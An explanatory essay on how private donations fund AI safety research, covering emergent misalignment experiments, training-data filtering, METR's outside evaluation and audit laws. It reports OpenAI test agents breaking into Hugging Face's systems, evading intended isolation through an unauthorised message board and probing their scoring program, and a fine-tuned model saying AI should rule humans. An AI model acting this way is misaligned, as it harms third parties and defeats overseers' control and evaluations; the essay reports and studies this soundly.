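AI safety research will probably depend more on wealth from AI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, has committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Even 1% of that $25 billion would roughly equal the field's current annual cost. With such funding, safety groups could grow much larger, but they would depend on the success of the companies they are supposed to check.

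### What four kinds of work need

How much a donation can achieve depends on the work it funds. A donor can pay for a researcher's time, but can't buy access to an unreleased model or the right to stop a company from releasing it.

| Kind of work | Money | Access to models | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and small-model experiments | Salaries and a few chips | Open weights, or services that anyone can buy | None |
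| Open research tools | Several years of salaries, sometimes a modest training run | Open weights, preferably with the training data | None |
| Independent evaluation | Specialist staff, often millions of dollars a year | Unreleased models and companies' internal records | None if the company cooperates, otherwise a power to demand records |
| Changes to how frontier models are trained and released | A frontier company's budget to test at full scale | Complete control of the model | The owner's consent, or a law that binds the owner |

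*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported a small experiment by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, several of them at Truthful AI, a small non-profit. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On selected questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model did not do this, and neither did a model they trained on secure code.

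In a further comparison, the user in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned something broader from the deception than how to write bad code.

Another team soon produced the same effect in models with only half a billion weights, which run on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's researchers then found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. A small group had discovered a problem that a leading company took seriously within months. But Betley and his colleagues had to buy the extra training of GPT-4o from OpenAI, which could have stopped offering it.

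**Open tools.** EleutherAI, a volunteer group that became an institute, worked with the UK AI Security Institute on *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested whether removing dangerous material from an open-weight model's training text could make the model safer. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo this with a little more training. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material about biological weapons.

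They then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of dangerous text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand, and performed as well as before on unrelated tasks. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, so filtering would not stop a user who can search for the right documents.

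Training each model on about 550 billion tokens of text would cost roughly $27,000–130,000 at the rental prices used earlier, which a few donors could pay. The team released the models so that others could test them, which is useful because few companies publish pairs of models that differ only in their training data. But nobody had to adopt the method, and a frontier company would have to check that it works in a much larger model.

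**Independent evaluation.** METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do, is funded mainly by donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In August 2026 it published an investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills.

METR examined how the agents had acted, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test.

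Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are looking for the scoring rules. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but readers have more reason to trust an account of a company's failure from people the company doesn't pay.

The investigation also shows the limits of outside evaluation. METR depended on OpenAI for records of the agents' messages and reasoning. Its report came about six weeks after the attack, which Hugging Face, the victim, had been the first to disclose. METR could explain what had gone wrong, but it had no power to stop the test or order changes afterwards.

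Anthropic has tested whether AI systems can do some of the research needed to correct other AI systems, which resembles Karnofsky's old idea of using a capable tool to work on safety. Its automated researchers mitigated all ten failures it assigned them. Anthropic also compared them with 28 human researchers, but with a caveat, so the result doesn't prove that the automated researchers are better than people. A fair comparison would give both sides the same time, computing power and information.

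Ten successes out of ten is also a small sample. If the automated researchers could mitigate only three-quarters of such failures, they would still get a perfect score about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). "Mitigated" is weaker than "eliminated", and a company is likely to choose failures it can already recognise and measure, while the most worrying ones may be those that nobody has noticed.

With foundation funding, an outside group could run similar experiments on open models, but it could not put the resulting corrections into Claude. Private individuals have influenced the training of frontier models much more by investing in companies than by donating to charities. Without Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other early investors, Anthropic might have started later or on worse terms. People disagree about whether their investments made AI safer, since Anthropic both does safety research and competes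 to build more powerful models.

### Can donors do enough?

People who think private funding can do much of the necessary work first point out that AI safety research was neglected. In 2015 hardly anyone except private donors was paying for it, and Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the little attention the problem had received was due in large part to people in the effective altruism community. Donors could act before there were products to regulate or voters who cared about the issue.

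The value of this head start depends on how long others would have taken and how much of the early work lasted. Companies and universities would probably have begun serious safety research by 2023, when millions of people were using language models that sometimes behaved badly. Donors therefore brought the field forward by roughly five to ten years. But MIRI itself abandoned much of its technical work from that period. The people who learned about the problem early have probably been more valuable than the theories, because they could switch to working on language models. AI companies and state institutes have since absorbed many of them.

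The other main argument for this kind of funding is independence. A company's safety staff can see more than METR can, but their employer decides what they may publish and has a reason to release its model on time. OpenAI's response to the work on insecure code shows that a small group can influence a company without having any power over it, if its finding is useful and easy to act on.

Critics reply that the most important findings may be hard for companies to act on and hard for outsiders to discover. A company will readily accept a correction that takes a few hundred training examples, but it has much less reason to accept a recommendation to delay a model for six months while competitors release theirs. An outside group can't force a delay, and may not even know there is a reason for one if the company controls what the group sees. MIRI acknowledged these limits when it turned to governments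 after two decades of trying to do without them.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could look at models during training and talk to the engineers, so the pledges would remove much of the problem of access.

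The companies' pledges to invite outside evaluators partly support the optimists, because donors had spent years paying for groups with the necessary skills. Without METR and similar organisations, the companies would have had few credible outsiders to invite. But the pledges came after a summer of incidents with AI agents, so the donors' work was probably not what finally changed the companies' minds. The pledges are also voluntary, so the companies can still restrict what evaluators see or publish, or end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

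Finding evaluators would be harder than paying them. If five companies each took ten evaluators at $250,000 a year, the total would be $12.5 million, little more than Moskovitz's one gift to MIRI. But fifty people is about one in twelve of everyone who works full-time on technical AI safety, and the companies can offer the same people far higher salaries. An evaluator paid by the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, so it would be better for a donor to pay the salaries.

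Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers from 2028. This supports the critics, because only a legislature could make audits compulsory. However, audits will remain voluntary for more than a year before then, and companies may release several generations of models in that time. An audit can also achieve very little if the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Financial auditors have had legal backing for decades, yet Arthur Andersen still approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that was paying it tens of millions of dollars a year.

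Donors can't supply the legal authority, but they can make it more useful by paying for things like better tests and people to train the auditors. They could also pay a group with no clients in the industry to check the auditors' work. The group would need the audit reports, which a company has little reason to hand over unless the law requires it.
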